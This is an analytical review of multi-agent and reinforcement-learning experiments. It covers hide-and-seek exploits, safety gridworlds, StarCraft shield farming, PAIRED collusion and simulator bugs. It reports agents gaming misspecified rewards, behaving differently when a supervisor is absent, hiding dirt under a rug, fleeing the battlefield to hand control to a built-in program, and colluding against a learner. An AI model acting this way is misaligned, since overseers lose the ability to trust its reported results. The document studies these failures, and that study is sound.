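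Walls made it possible for agents to exclude others even when every agent had the beam. On maps with four walled regions, each with a single entrance, the harvest became much less equal. The agent that first learned to keep the others out harvested the most. Its lead faded when the four regions were equally rich but persisted when one region was richer. With more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage. The agents all had the same abilities, but someone who saw only the final scores could easily mistake a head start in learning for a difference in skill. Researchers have since tried language models in similar shared-resource games.

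### Hunters with different roles

The wolves in Wolfpack hunted together, but they did not clearly divide the work. Some animals do, with one driving the prey while another blocks its escape. Biologists have often thought that this requires understanding what a partner intends. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple learners could do it.

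Their world is an open square rather than a grid, and every agent observes the positions and velocities of the others, so sight is not limited. Predators chase a single prey. A predator receives 1 for a capture and −1 for leaving the square, and the prey receives −1 for being captured or leaving the square. Each agent learns independently by a form of deep Q-learning over a million episodes. The researchers varied the number of predators from one to three, their speed relative to the prey, and whether all predators received the reward for a capture or only the one that made it.

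When the predators were at least as fast as the prey, even a lone one succeeded almost every time, and extra hunters added little. When they were slower, a lone predator rarely succeeded. Groups did better, but this alone does not show teamwork, because more hunters also means more chances. If one predator succeeds with probability $H_1$ and $n$ predators hunt independently, the group succeeds with probability

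$$H_n = 1 - (1 - H_1)^n$$

For example, if a lone predator catches the prey in 10 percent of hunts, two acting independently should catch it in 19 percent and three in about 27 percent. The trained groups did much better than this formula predicted, except for pairs whose members were rewarded only for their own captures.

With a shared reward, the pairs also divided the work. One predator spent its time in much the same places as the prey, with a correlation of 0.65 between their maps of positions. The other waited elsewhere to block the escape, so its map had almost no correlation with the prey's (0.01). With individual rewards, both predators followed the prey closely, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. This makes sense because a blocker would earn nothing when its partner made the capture. Groups of three did about equally well under either reward, and the researchers suggest that the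 edges of the square helped them trap the prey.

Tsutsui and colleagues then wrote rules for two predators, based mainly on which one was closer to the prey and how far away the prey was, and the rules reproduced the pattern. This shows that such hunting needs no model of a partner's intentions, but not that the trained networks follow those rules. The researchers gave the two predators different rules from the start and took the ambush points from the trained agents. The trained agents had to work out for themselves how to behave differently from each other and where to ambush.

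Finally, ten men played the prey with a joystick against the slower predators. Larger groups again caught the prey more often and more quickly, although the predators had never faced a human. Lone predators sometimes behaved oddly, such as staying in one place. The human players escaped less often than the trained prey had. Hunts in which the prey left the square also counted as successes, so a player's steering error could give the predators a win.

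Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined group hunting on a much larger scale. They alternated between prey that one predator could catch and prey that only a group could catch, and found that grouping changed with the type of prey available. Joining a group was a built-in action and members split the catch automatically, so the agents only had to learn when to group.

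### Trading by a campfire

In Garbus and Pollack's *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four agents forage on a grid with fruit in the two left corners and greens in the two right ones. Each agent sees a 7 by 7 window. It can move, stand still, pick up food, or put down half a unit of either kind. There is no action for trading, so the agents have to invent any trade using these actions.

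At every step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries. Eating one kind earns a reward of 0.1, and eating both earns 1. Agents also earn a reward for collecting food, but only if it is newly grown, so the invented forager's trick of dropping and retrieving the same apple would not work.

At night, an agent loses up to 10 units of reward for each step it spends in the dark. A campfire in the middle lights a 3 by 3 area where the agents can wait safely. The night lasts 24 steps, so they spend a long time close together with little to do.

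The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. After about 10,000 rounds of training, they foraged by day and waited by the fire at night. They did little else for the next 45,000 rounds, then began to exchange food. In four of five runs, they settled into two pairs. The partners stood one square apart, each put down half a unit of food, and then they swapped places to pick up what the other had left.

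Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance protected the agents from cheating, and tested this by controlling one agent at a time. When the controlled agent took back its offer or tried to grab its partner's food without leaving any, the partner always recovered its own food. Outsiders, however, stole from seven of the eight pairs at least once. The researchers also kept the usual partners away from the fire to see whether agents from different pairs would trade. Some exchanged almost as much as before, but many exchanged nothing. At least some agents had learned a routine with a particular partner rather than a general willingness to trade.

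In the fifth run, two agents shared a fruit patch and a third had all the greens from another patch. At night, the third agent put some greens down, and one of the fruit gatherers went to collect them, leaving the other two to trade undisturbed. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. When they controlled the third agent and left no greens out, the same fruit gatherer interfered with the trade. This shows that the greens affected the gatherer's behaviour, but not that the third agent left them as a distraction, since rewards could have reinforced the whole sequence without any such intent.

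The researchers also lowered the night penalty from 10 to 3 and to zero, with five runs of each. With a penalty of 3, the agents stayed out later to collect both foods themselves and traded less. They lost more reward to the night penalty than agents facing a penalty of 10, and ended up with less reward overall. Trading would have earned them more, but they never properly learned it. With no penalty, some agents left surplus food for others but got almost nothing in return, even after ten days of training, whereas the campfire runs had produced reliable trading within four days.

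Learning stalled here, as in the Stag Hunt. Calling the agents selfish when they do not trade would be a mistake, because their rewards for eating were the same in every version. The versions differed in how often the agents met and how heavily they were penalised for being in the dark. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because a lower penalty both weakens the reason to gather at the fire and lets agents collect both foods alone with a smaller loss of reward. Garbus and Pollack mention rough ground between the patches as another way to discourage the second trip, which could help to separate the two effects.

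### Worlds built around a known flaw

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built the small worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* around problems they already knew about, whereas researchers in the experiments described so far set up a world and waited to see what would happen. In each gridworld, the agent learns from a visible reward, and a hidden performance function scores how well it does what the designers want. If the reward and the performance function differ, the world tests how an agent behaves under a misspecified reward.

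The grids are at most 10 by 10, and the agent sees the whole board. It can move in four directions for up to 100 steps. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They repeated this 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so their results are for agents that had learned fairly well.

One world is a miniature of the boat race. The agent receives a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, while the hidden score counts its progress round the track. Both algorithms learned to step back and forth on one arrow. In another world, the agent should water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. In a third, the agent is punished only when it takes a shortcut while a supervisor is present, and both algorithms took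 the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

Unlike circling in CoastRunners, stepping back and forth in the miniature earns no more than driving round the track, so the agents probably learned this cheat because it is easier to find.

Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither algorithm had access to the hidden score. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often agents find loopholes in ordinary worlds. The suite is more useful for testing remedies, although its designers note that passing such tests cannot prove that a problem is absent.

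Some of the other worlds show how much behaviour can depend on the learning algorithm even when the reward is correct. In one, an agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking it makes nine in ten of the agent's later actions random. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its normal rule, Q-learning, which values an action as if the agent would make the best choices afterwards. It learned to avoid the whisky when the researchers switched it to Sarsa, which takes account of what the agent actually does next. The two agents differed only in this rule, though an observer might call one reckless and the other prudent.

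The suite mostly leaves out problems with several agents, which its designers found hard to express in a grid. One world contains an opponent, which hides a reward in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent is less likely to choose. The Rainbow agent learned to walk into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves sent it left or right. This made the agent unpredictable, so what looks like a malfunction worked fairly well until the share of random moves fell towards 1 percent.

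In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) builds a similar flaw and tries to repair it. Osei trained a single cleaning robot on a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the squares that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

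Before training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and one that cleaned it up scored 23.9, so the proxy barely distinguishes them. But hiding dirt takes one action once the robot is standing on it, while cleaning takes a trip to the bin. As in the miniature boat race, the agent learned the easier behaviour. On the single layout used for training, a deep Q-learner rewarded by the sensor scored 23 and delivered no dirt to the bin.

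Osei's remedy subtracts 2 from the reward each time the robot covers dirt and again if it is still carrying dirt at the end. The retrained robot also scored 23 on the sensor, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei also proves that, over any episode,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

where the cost counts the pieces of dirt that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. If a designer capped the cost at $K$, deliveries could never fall more than $K$ short of the proxy gain. Osei did not train a robot under such a cap.

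The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the repaired robot also trained for longer (800 episodes, against 500 for the original) and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards its old level. This suggests that the penalty was not enough by itself. Training one robot with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, for equally long, would show the effect of each.

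Some of the reported details also conflict. Osei writes that the repaired robot never abandoned dirt, but it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece, because its cost was 1 and it covered nothing. The original robot's score of 23 implies that three squares changed, since 20 counted as clean at the start, but the paper lists only two.

The remedy requires enough information to work out the true reward, because subtracting the cost from the proxy gain in the equation leaves exactly the number of deliveries. Here the designer can measure the cost because the simulator records every use of a rug. A designer who had only the cheap sensor could not apply the penalty, because that sensor gives the same reading for a covered square as for a clean one.

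## Hide-and-seek: six strategies, two of them resting on a design oversight

Researchers at OpenAI discovered a flaw in their hide-and-seek simulation only when the agents began to use it, whereas the designers of the much smaller safety gridworlds knew in advance which flaws their agents might exploit. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play the game in a simulated physical world. The agents developed six strategies in turn, and the last two depend on an oversight in how the researchers had programmed movement.

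### The game

Each team has one to three agents. The play area has randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place so that nobody can move it. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent receives the positions and velocities of objects and other agents only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 sensors that measure distances all around it.

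A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96, called the preparation phase, and nobody earns a reward for hiding or seeking then. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any hider. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, gets −10. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp.

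Hiders do most of their building before these rewards start, so training has to weight distant rewards heavily. The discount factor is 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away keeps about 83 percent of its value, compared with 38 percent under the foragers' factor of 0.99.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play. One neural network controlled every hider and seeker, though each agent acted only on its own observations. As the network improved, the opponents it faced improved too. When they gave each agent a separate network, all six stages still appeared, but the agents needed more games to reach them.

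The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, which the campfire traders also used. Here a second network, the critic, predicts the return from any point in the game. If an agent does better than the critic predicted, training makes its recent actions more likely. The agents don't use the critic when they play, so the researchers could let it see the whole world, including whatever was hidden from the agent.

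This probably helps because an agent can't always see its own mistakes. Suppose the hiders leave an unlocked ramp near their shelter. A critic that sees the ramp can predict a lower return at once, even if no hider is looking at it. If a hider then locks the ramp, the prediction rises and training can reinforce the action without waiting for the end of the game. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agent could see, training with the same computing budget never got past the third stage.

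### Six stages

| Stage | Team that changes | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early on |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | They drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | They lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building | About 110 million |
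| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | They ride a box to the fort and jump in | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | They lock the boxes and ramps before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching the agents and by measuring how far they moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Some stages stand out in these measurements, such as fort building, which brought a large increase in moving and locking boxes during the preparation phase. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, so anyone relying on the measurements alone could have missed it.

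The reward is an even poorer guide, because the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing. This was probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Larger teams shared the work, but not very efficiently. Two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than one, and three locked 36 percent more.

### How to ride a box

By the fourth stage, the hiders had locked the ramps far from their fort. The seekers could not unlock the ramps but could still climb them. They learned to drag a loose box next to a locked ramp and use the ramp to get onto the box, which was too high to climb directly. They then moved the box across the floor while standing on it and jumped from it into the fort.

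A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. In the simulation, the movement action applies an outside force to the agent, as if it had a small rocket on its back, whether or not it is touching the ground. On the floor this looks like walking. When an agent on top of a box uses the grab action, it attaches itself to the box, and the force moves both of them.

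This is better described as an oversight in the design of the agents' bodies than as a bug in the physics simulator, which is what Dharna and colleagues call it. The physics engine correctly calculated the effect of a force that should not have been there. Either way, it counts as an environment bug, because the designers wanted agents that move along the ground.

The fifth stage depends on this force, because a seeker on top of a box could not otherwise move it. The sixth stage is a defence against the fifth, so it depends on the force too. If the movement action had worked only on the ground, the sequence might well have ended after four stages, with ramp defence. Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, and according to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages surprised them. The surprising stages were therefore the two that depend on the oversight,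 and the total of six is partly a result of how the simulator was designed.

Agents without the extra force might have found another way into the fort. The researchers could have tested this by changing the movement action and training for another 400 million games, but they don't report doing so.

### What competition explains

Baker and colleagues attribute the whole sequence of strategies to competition. As the agents learn, they create new tasks for one another, a process the researchers call an autocurriculum. Changing opponents give an agent in hide-and-seek a reason to learn something it would otherwise ignore, whereas a changing partner made learning harder for the wolves.

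If seekers on open ground find a hider after 20 steps and keep it in view for the remaining 124, they each earn −20 + 124 = 104. Fetching a ramp first might delay them until step 60 and reduce their return to −60 + 84 = 24, so training discourages it. Once the hiders have sealed themselves in a fort, seekers who only chase earn −144, and fetching the ramp becomes the best choice.

After the hiders start locking the ramps away, the seekers' return falls back to −144. If surfing takes 100 steps, it earns −100 + 44 = −56, which is much better than −144. The seekers would have had no reason to learn surfing on open ground.

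Competition explains why surfing became worth learning, but whether a new strategy can follow ramp defence also depends on what the simulator allows. If surfing were impossible and the hiders had locked both ramps and closed every gap, the seekers would earn −144 whatever they did. No action would bring more reward than any other, and the hiders would face no new threat. In this experiment, about 270 million games passed between ramp defence and box surfing, more than twice as many as in all the earlier stages combined.

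Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in their world are bounded and probably will not go beyond the six. They also suggest that self-play in a sufficiently complex world could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. The experiment is good evidence that competing agents can find the strategies a world contains, including one its designers had overlooked. It is much weaker evidence for open-ended growth, because the agents had found all the strategies the designers foresaw after about a quarter of the training.

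The researchers also compared competition with curiosity by training agents that had no opponents and earned a reward for reaching situations they had seldom visited. When the researchers counted only the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes a great deal. When they counted everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, the agents moved boxes much less, because almost any small change then counted as new. The researchers had to base the reward on boxes specifically to get agents to use them, which they never had to do in hide-and-seek. This supports their view that competition directs learning towards useful objects, but it doesn't separate the effect of an opponent that keeps changing from that of one that is merely difficult. Training seekers from scratch against hiders that already build forts and never improve would help separate the two effects.

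In another game, the hiders found an unplanned strategy that exploited a gap in the rules rather than faulty physics. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The rules stopped the seekers from moving themselves during this phase, but nobody had thought to stop the hiders from moving them.

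### Exploits and repairs

Dharna and colleagues report an exploit that came before box surfing. The earliest versions of the world had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, describes hiders running endlessly with a box, but only in rare cases. Both accounts could be true if hiders rarely discovered the trick but always won once they had.

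The reward was arguably correct here, because the hiders really were out of sight. The designers had left out the unstated rule that hide-and-seek takes place within a limited area. They fixed this by putting walls around the world and adding the penalty for leaving.

The hiders then learned to push objects through the new walls. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulated contact between ramp and wall failed and the ramp slid out of the play area, where no seeker could use it. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In a simpler version of the game, agents also lose reward for taking an object outside the play area, which removes the benefit of getting rid of a ramp.

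Which exploits the researchers repaired affected how many stages they found. If they had left the world without a boundary, hiders could have escaped by running and would have had little reason to build forts, so the sequence might have stopped almost immediately. If they had also repaired box surfing, the sequence would probably have stopped at four stages. Repairing exploits selectively is a sensible way to build an interesting environment, but it means that the six stages do not follow from the rules of hide-and-seek alone.

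### Scale and walls

The number of stages also depends on how the researchers trained the agents. Each update to the network uses a batch of recent experience, by default 64,000 pieces of ten steps each. With that setting, the agents reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. (The figure in the main account is 110 million games, and Baker and colleagues do not explain the difference.) At the same speed, reaching the sixth stage would take nearly five days.

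Batches of 32,000 pieces also worked, with about the same number of games but more hours of training. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games OpenAI allowed. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that agents rarely use a ramp successfully at first, so a small batch contains too few examples to stand out from chance variation. A laboratory with a smaller computing budget could have run the same game and reported two or three strategies instead of six.

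Baker and colleagues also conclude that the sequence is fairly robust as long as the world varies from game to game, and that fewer stages appear when it varies less. Their results suggest a narrower conclusion, because all six stages appeared whenever there were randomly placed walls, even when each team had only one agent and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages, and single agents reached only two. In most of the two-stage cases, the hiders ran away while holding a box as a shield.

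Removing the walls makes the games less varied, but it also makes a fort harder to build, because the hiders have to close every side with boxes. A simpler version helps to separate these two effects. It has a single room whose walls stay in the same place, though its doors move, and a hider can make it safe by pushing boxes into the doorways. This version varies much less than the main one, yet it produces the first four stages. Having walls to build against therefore seems to matter at least as much as varying their position.

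### Tests outside the game

If each stage added to a general ability to use objects, agents trained on hide-and-seek should learn related tasks faster. Baker and colleagues tested this on five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects, comparing the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and agents trained with a curiosity reward.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents on the fourth, which tested whether an agent could track how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall on each side. The fifth task was to build a shelter round a cylinder. Although the hide-and-seek agents had built forts for hundreds of millions of games, they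 learned this more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better. OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the sixth were 20 percent better at locking a box and returning than agents from the first, so memory and navigation seem to have improved. Agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, moved and arranged boxes about as well as later ones. They were also very good at keeping track of hidden boxes, an ability that disappeared after that stage.

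Baker and colleagues suggest that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse, and that the agents carried over ways of representing the world but not the skills themselves. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents had learned to build forts only in the circumstances of the game. They coped well with small changes to that game, such as four to six hiders or an extra ramp. Either way, the number of strategies is a poor measure of how much general skill the agents acquired. In Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work is meant to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

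### What later experiments reproduced

The first four stages have reappeared several times. In *SRL* (2023), Mei, Fu and colleagues reran the original game on a new training system and reached solutions of the same quality up to five times faster. They list the first four stages but not box surfing. Their co-author Yi Wu had also worked on the original experiment, so this was not a fully independent check. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports the same four stages in the simpler one-room game, using a program to choose where the boxes and ramp start, but shows the full sequence for only one training run. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also finds four stages in a one-room version. In *AgentGarten* (2026), pretrained agents built barriers and climbed ramps.

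The absence of surfing from the one-room games does not show that it is rare, because hiders there can pull the only ramp into the room and block the doors with the boxes, leaving the seekers nothing to climb or ride. Surfing appeared under several different settings in Baker and colleagues' own world, so that simulator produced it reliably.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) departs much further from the original. Its agents can fly, which makes ramps pointless, so the researchers replaced them with windows and doors that hiders can block. They also rewarded the hiders for closing an opening and led them through four levels of increasing difficulty. Chasing and fort building reappeared, but ramp defence and box surfing could not. The researchers count flying up through a window as a form of ramp use.

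The forts in this replication are weak evidence for an autocurriculum. In the original, hiders built forts without any reward for building, whereas here they were rewarded directly for closed doors. In a comparison without the graded levels, the hiders only learned to run away. The seekers' reward fell sharply when they later trained against hiders that could build forts, and the replication reports no new strategy in response.

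The replication's hiders also reportedly learned to build shelters much sooner, after 2.3 million steps compared with 6 billion in OpenAI's experiment. The replication paper gives OpenAI's figure as 25 million steps, but that is the number of games, each 240 steps long. The corrected comparison still means little, because the replication's task was easier and its reward more direct.

This simulator had different flaws from OpenAI's, as one would expect if exploits depend on the details of each program. Seekers sometimes passed through walls after a fast collision, and hiders wedged themselves into corners of the boundary to avoid a large penalty for being hit.

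In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) tried to produce a similar arms race in a different game. Agents in a flat, walled room can strike one another, pick up items that restore health, and place boxes. A circular safe zone gradually shrinks to nothing, and anyone outside it loses health. Some versions had two opposing agents, and others had two teams of two.

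The agents learned to follow the safe zone and collect the health items, but they did not develop a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies. In two versions with single opponents, they learned not to attack each other. In most other versions, they tended to spread out across the room, which Fanti interprets as a way to avoid being killed. They hardly ever used the boxes.

Fanti calls the two peaceful versions moderately competitive, but their rewards discouraged killing. An agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and the game ended when only one agent was left, so an agent that killed its opponent also ended its own rewards. In a version where the game continued until both were dead, agents attacked almost any opponent within reach. The teams in hide-and-seek have no shared interest, because every point one team gains is a point the other loses.

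Fanti lists other design flaws. Health items worked just as well at full health, so agents had no reason to save or share them. A team also lost nothing directly when one member died. Fanti trained each version for only 10 million steps, equivalent to about 42,000 games of hide-and-seek. OpenAI's agents needed some 25 million games before they built their first forts. The experiment shows that putting agents in conflict does not quickly produce complex strategies, but it ended far too early to show whether they would have appeared later.

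## Case reports: agents that exploited the reward or the code

OpenAI described the exploits in hide-and-seek when it published its results, which is unusual. Researchers who find agents using a loophole normally close it, rerun the experiment and write up only the final version. Other people hear about the loophole in conversation, if at all. Two groups have tried to publish such stories, using accounts from the people who ran the experiments where they could.

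### Two collections

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In digital evolution, a computer typically scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning, and designers can misspecify it in the same way.

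The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The paper describes itself as fact-checked, and its main safeguard is that the people who ran the experiments in the chosen submissions are co-authors.

Dharna and colleagues produced their collection in August 2026 as a sequel covering machine learning more widely. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and ten come from published papers, interviews and posts. The group advertised for stories on social media and approached researchers who had told them one before. They asked anyone with a second-hand story to name someone who could give a first-hand account, and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before final publication. A supplement lists the source of each anecdote.

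In their call, they asked for a short summary, with more detail to follow if they chose the story. They did not ask for code or training logs, so the new accounts probably rely a good deal on memory.

### Farming enemy shields

Two of the new accounts concern the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built on the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Two small armies fight, with a separate learning agent controlling each unit on one side and the game's built-in program controlling the other.

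The designers wanted the agents to win battles, but gave them rewards for progress as well. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward at each step, which amounts to

$$R = \sum_{e} \Delta\text{Health}(e) + 10K + 200W$$

where $\Delta\text{Health}(e)$ is the health that enemy $e$ lost during the step, $K$ is the number of enemies killed, and $W$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. Some units also have a shield on top of their health, and damage to shields counts too. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, all the agents on a team share the reward, and a scaling factor is meant to keep the total for a battle between 0 and 20.

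A unit's shield grows back if nobody attacks the unit for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams learned to exploit this. Instead of killing an enemy when they could, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

Figures from *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) show why this was worthwhile. Suppose the enemy army is a single stalker, a unit with 80 points of health and 80 of shield. Killing it outright earns 160 + 10 + 200 = 370, or 20 after scaling. A team that strips the shield five times, backing off in between to let it regrow, earns 400, or 21.6 after scaling, without killing the stalker. If the team then kills it just before time runs out, it earns another 290 before scaling.

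A shot from another stalker removes 13 points of shield or 17 of health, so it takes seven shots to remove the shield and five more to kill the unit. The last five shots earn 58 points each on average, compared with about 11 for each shot at the shield, but they also end the battle. An agent that heavily discounts later rewards would therefore kill the enemy, while one that discounts them less has reason to keep it alive.

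The cycle also requires teamwork, because the shield would not regrow if even one unit kept firing. In a sense, the agents had learned the coordination that the benchmark was designed to test.

The loophole exists because the team earns points for removing a shield and loses none when it returns. If the reward subtracted the regrown points, a full cycle would earn nothing, much as potential-based shaping cancelled the forager's gain from picking up and dropping an apple. The original reward function does not allow this subtraction. *UneVEn* (2020) reports using a setting called "reward only positive", and *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* describes a reward that is never below zero. The team therefore loses no points in a step where shields only recover.

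Samvelyan does not say how his team noticed the cycle, though a total above 20 would have been a clue. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the exploit but do not say how. Four years after the benchmark came out, *SMAClite* still warned that totals could exceed 20 because shields and health regenerate, so agents could apparently still be rewarded twice for depleting the same shields or health in at least one version.

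### Leaving the battlefield

Jakob Foerster contributed the other StarCraft account. The researchers had left out the shaping rewards, so the agents presumably earned a reward only for winning. The reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

Researchers watching the battles saw the agents run out of the area where the training software could control them. Once a team had left, StarCraft II's built-in program took over its units and fought competently.

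A plot of the reward could not have revealed this, because the teams were winning more often. After the handover, the built-in program was in effect playing against itself. With equal armies it should win about half the time, which is more than beginners firing at random could manage. As in the miniature boat race, the agents found the behaviour that was easier to learn. Walking out of the area is simpler than learning when to shoot, whom to shoot and when to retreat, all in coordination with other learners.

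The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over. They could have checked their diagnosis by replacing the trained agents with a script that walked straight to the edge. If the script had won as often as the agents, that would have meant the training had taught them nothing about combat.

### Collusion in PAIRED

The third case involves agents that train one another. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to produce a steady supply of suitable training tasks. One agent, the adversary, designs the tasks. Two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary and the antagonist are rewarded for a large gap between the two learners' returns,

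$$G_{\text{antagonist}} - G_{\text{protagonist}}$$

and the protagonist is rewarded for a small one.

Suppose solving a task earns 10. The gap between the two learners' returns is 0 if the task is impossible, because both earn 0, and also if it is trivial, because both earn 10. The adversary does better with a task that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot yet, where the returns might be 10 and 4. As the protagonist improves, the gap closes and the adversary has to find a harder task. In theory, this keeps the tasks difficult but possible.

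Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot, where the adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints as it moved instead of designing a task in advance. Training failed, and the researchers saw that the adversary seemed to apply much stronger forces when the protagonist was in control than when the antagonist was. This gives the antagonist a return of 10 and the protagonist a return of 0, the largest gap possible. Neither agent can learn much this way, because the protagonist's task is hopeless and the antagonist's is easy.

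The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two learners apart. They suggest the protagonist and antagonist had begun to move differently, so the robot's position revealed which of them was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognise. One could test this by running the antagonist's policy in the protagonist's place. Gentler forces would mean the adversary was responding to how the robot moved.

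Dharna and colleagues call this collusion, classify it as a case of gamed rewards, and report no fix. The adversary and the antagonist needed no agreement to collude, because both benefited from the same gap. The case also fits the description of an interaction failure, since the three rewards look sound as long as both learners face the same task. They automatically do if the task is fixed before play, but they may not if it involves forces that depend on what the robot is doing.

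### Energy from nowhere

Artificial-life researchers met similar problems decades earlier. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims, a co-author of the 2018 collection, evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a physics simulation. When he bred them for jumping, they evolved to exploit a bug in the collision code. Knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw the creature into the air, until Sims fixed the bug.

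The collection does not explain that error in detail, but it explains a similar one in a later simulator by Cheney and colleagues. To save computing time, their program used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between steps. The program corrected the overlap by pushing them upwards, and the energy from these pushes made them vibrate across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program chose its time step.

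Sims's swimming creatures exploited a different weakness. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which treats each part's speed and the force on it as constant during a short time step. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$ and a time step of $h$, a standard calculation shows that this method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + \omega^2 h^2$$

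With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains 0.4 percent in energy per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains 39 percent. The creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the formula shows why fast movement gave them much more energy than slow strokes. They learned to twitch small body parts quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

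*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes another simulated world, where creatures needed energy to survive but an error in the energy accounting let them give birth without using any. One species hardly moved and spent most of its time mating. It then ate its young or mated with them to produce more.

Suppose a newborn contains 10 units of energy. If its parents lose no energy when it is born, they gain 10 units by eating it. If they have to supply those 10 units, eating it can at most return them, and the parents still lose any energy they used for moving or mating. A programmer could catch the error by comparing the total energy in the simulation before and after each birth.

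The list cites a 1994 paper by Larry Yaeger on a simulation called PolyWorld as the source of the case. The entry is an anonymously submitted one-sentence summary, so it is weaker evidence than Sims's own account. This kind of error is still plausible, since the same list mentions a game designer who had to remove a strategy that let creatures gain energy by suffocating themselves.

### Repairing the reward or the world

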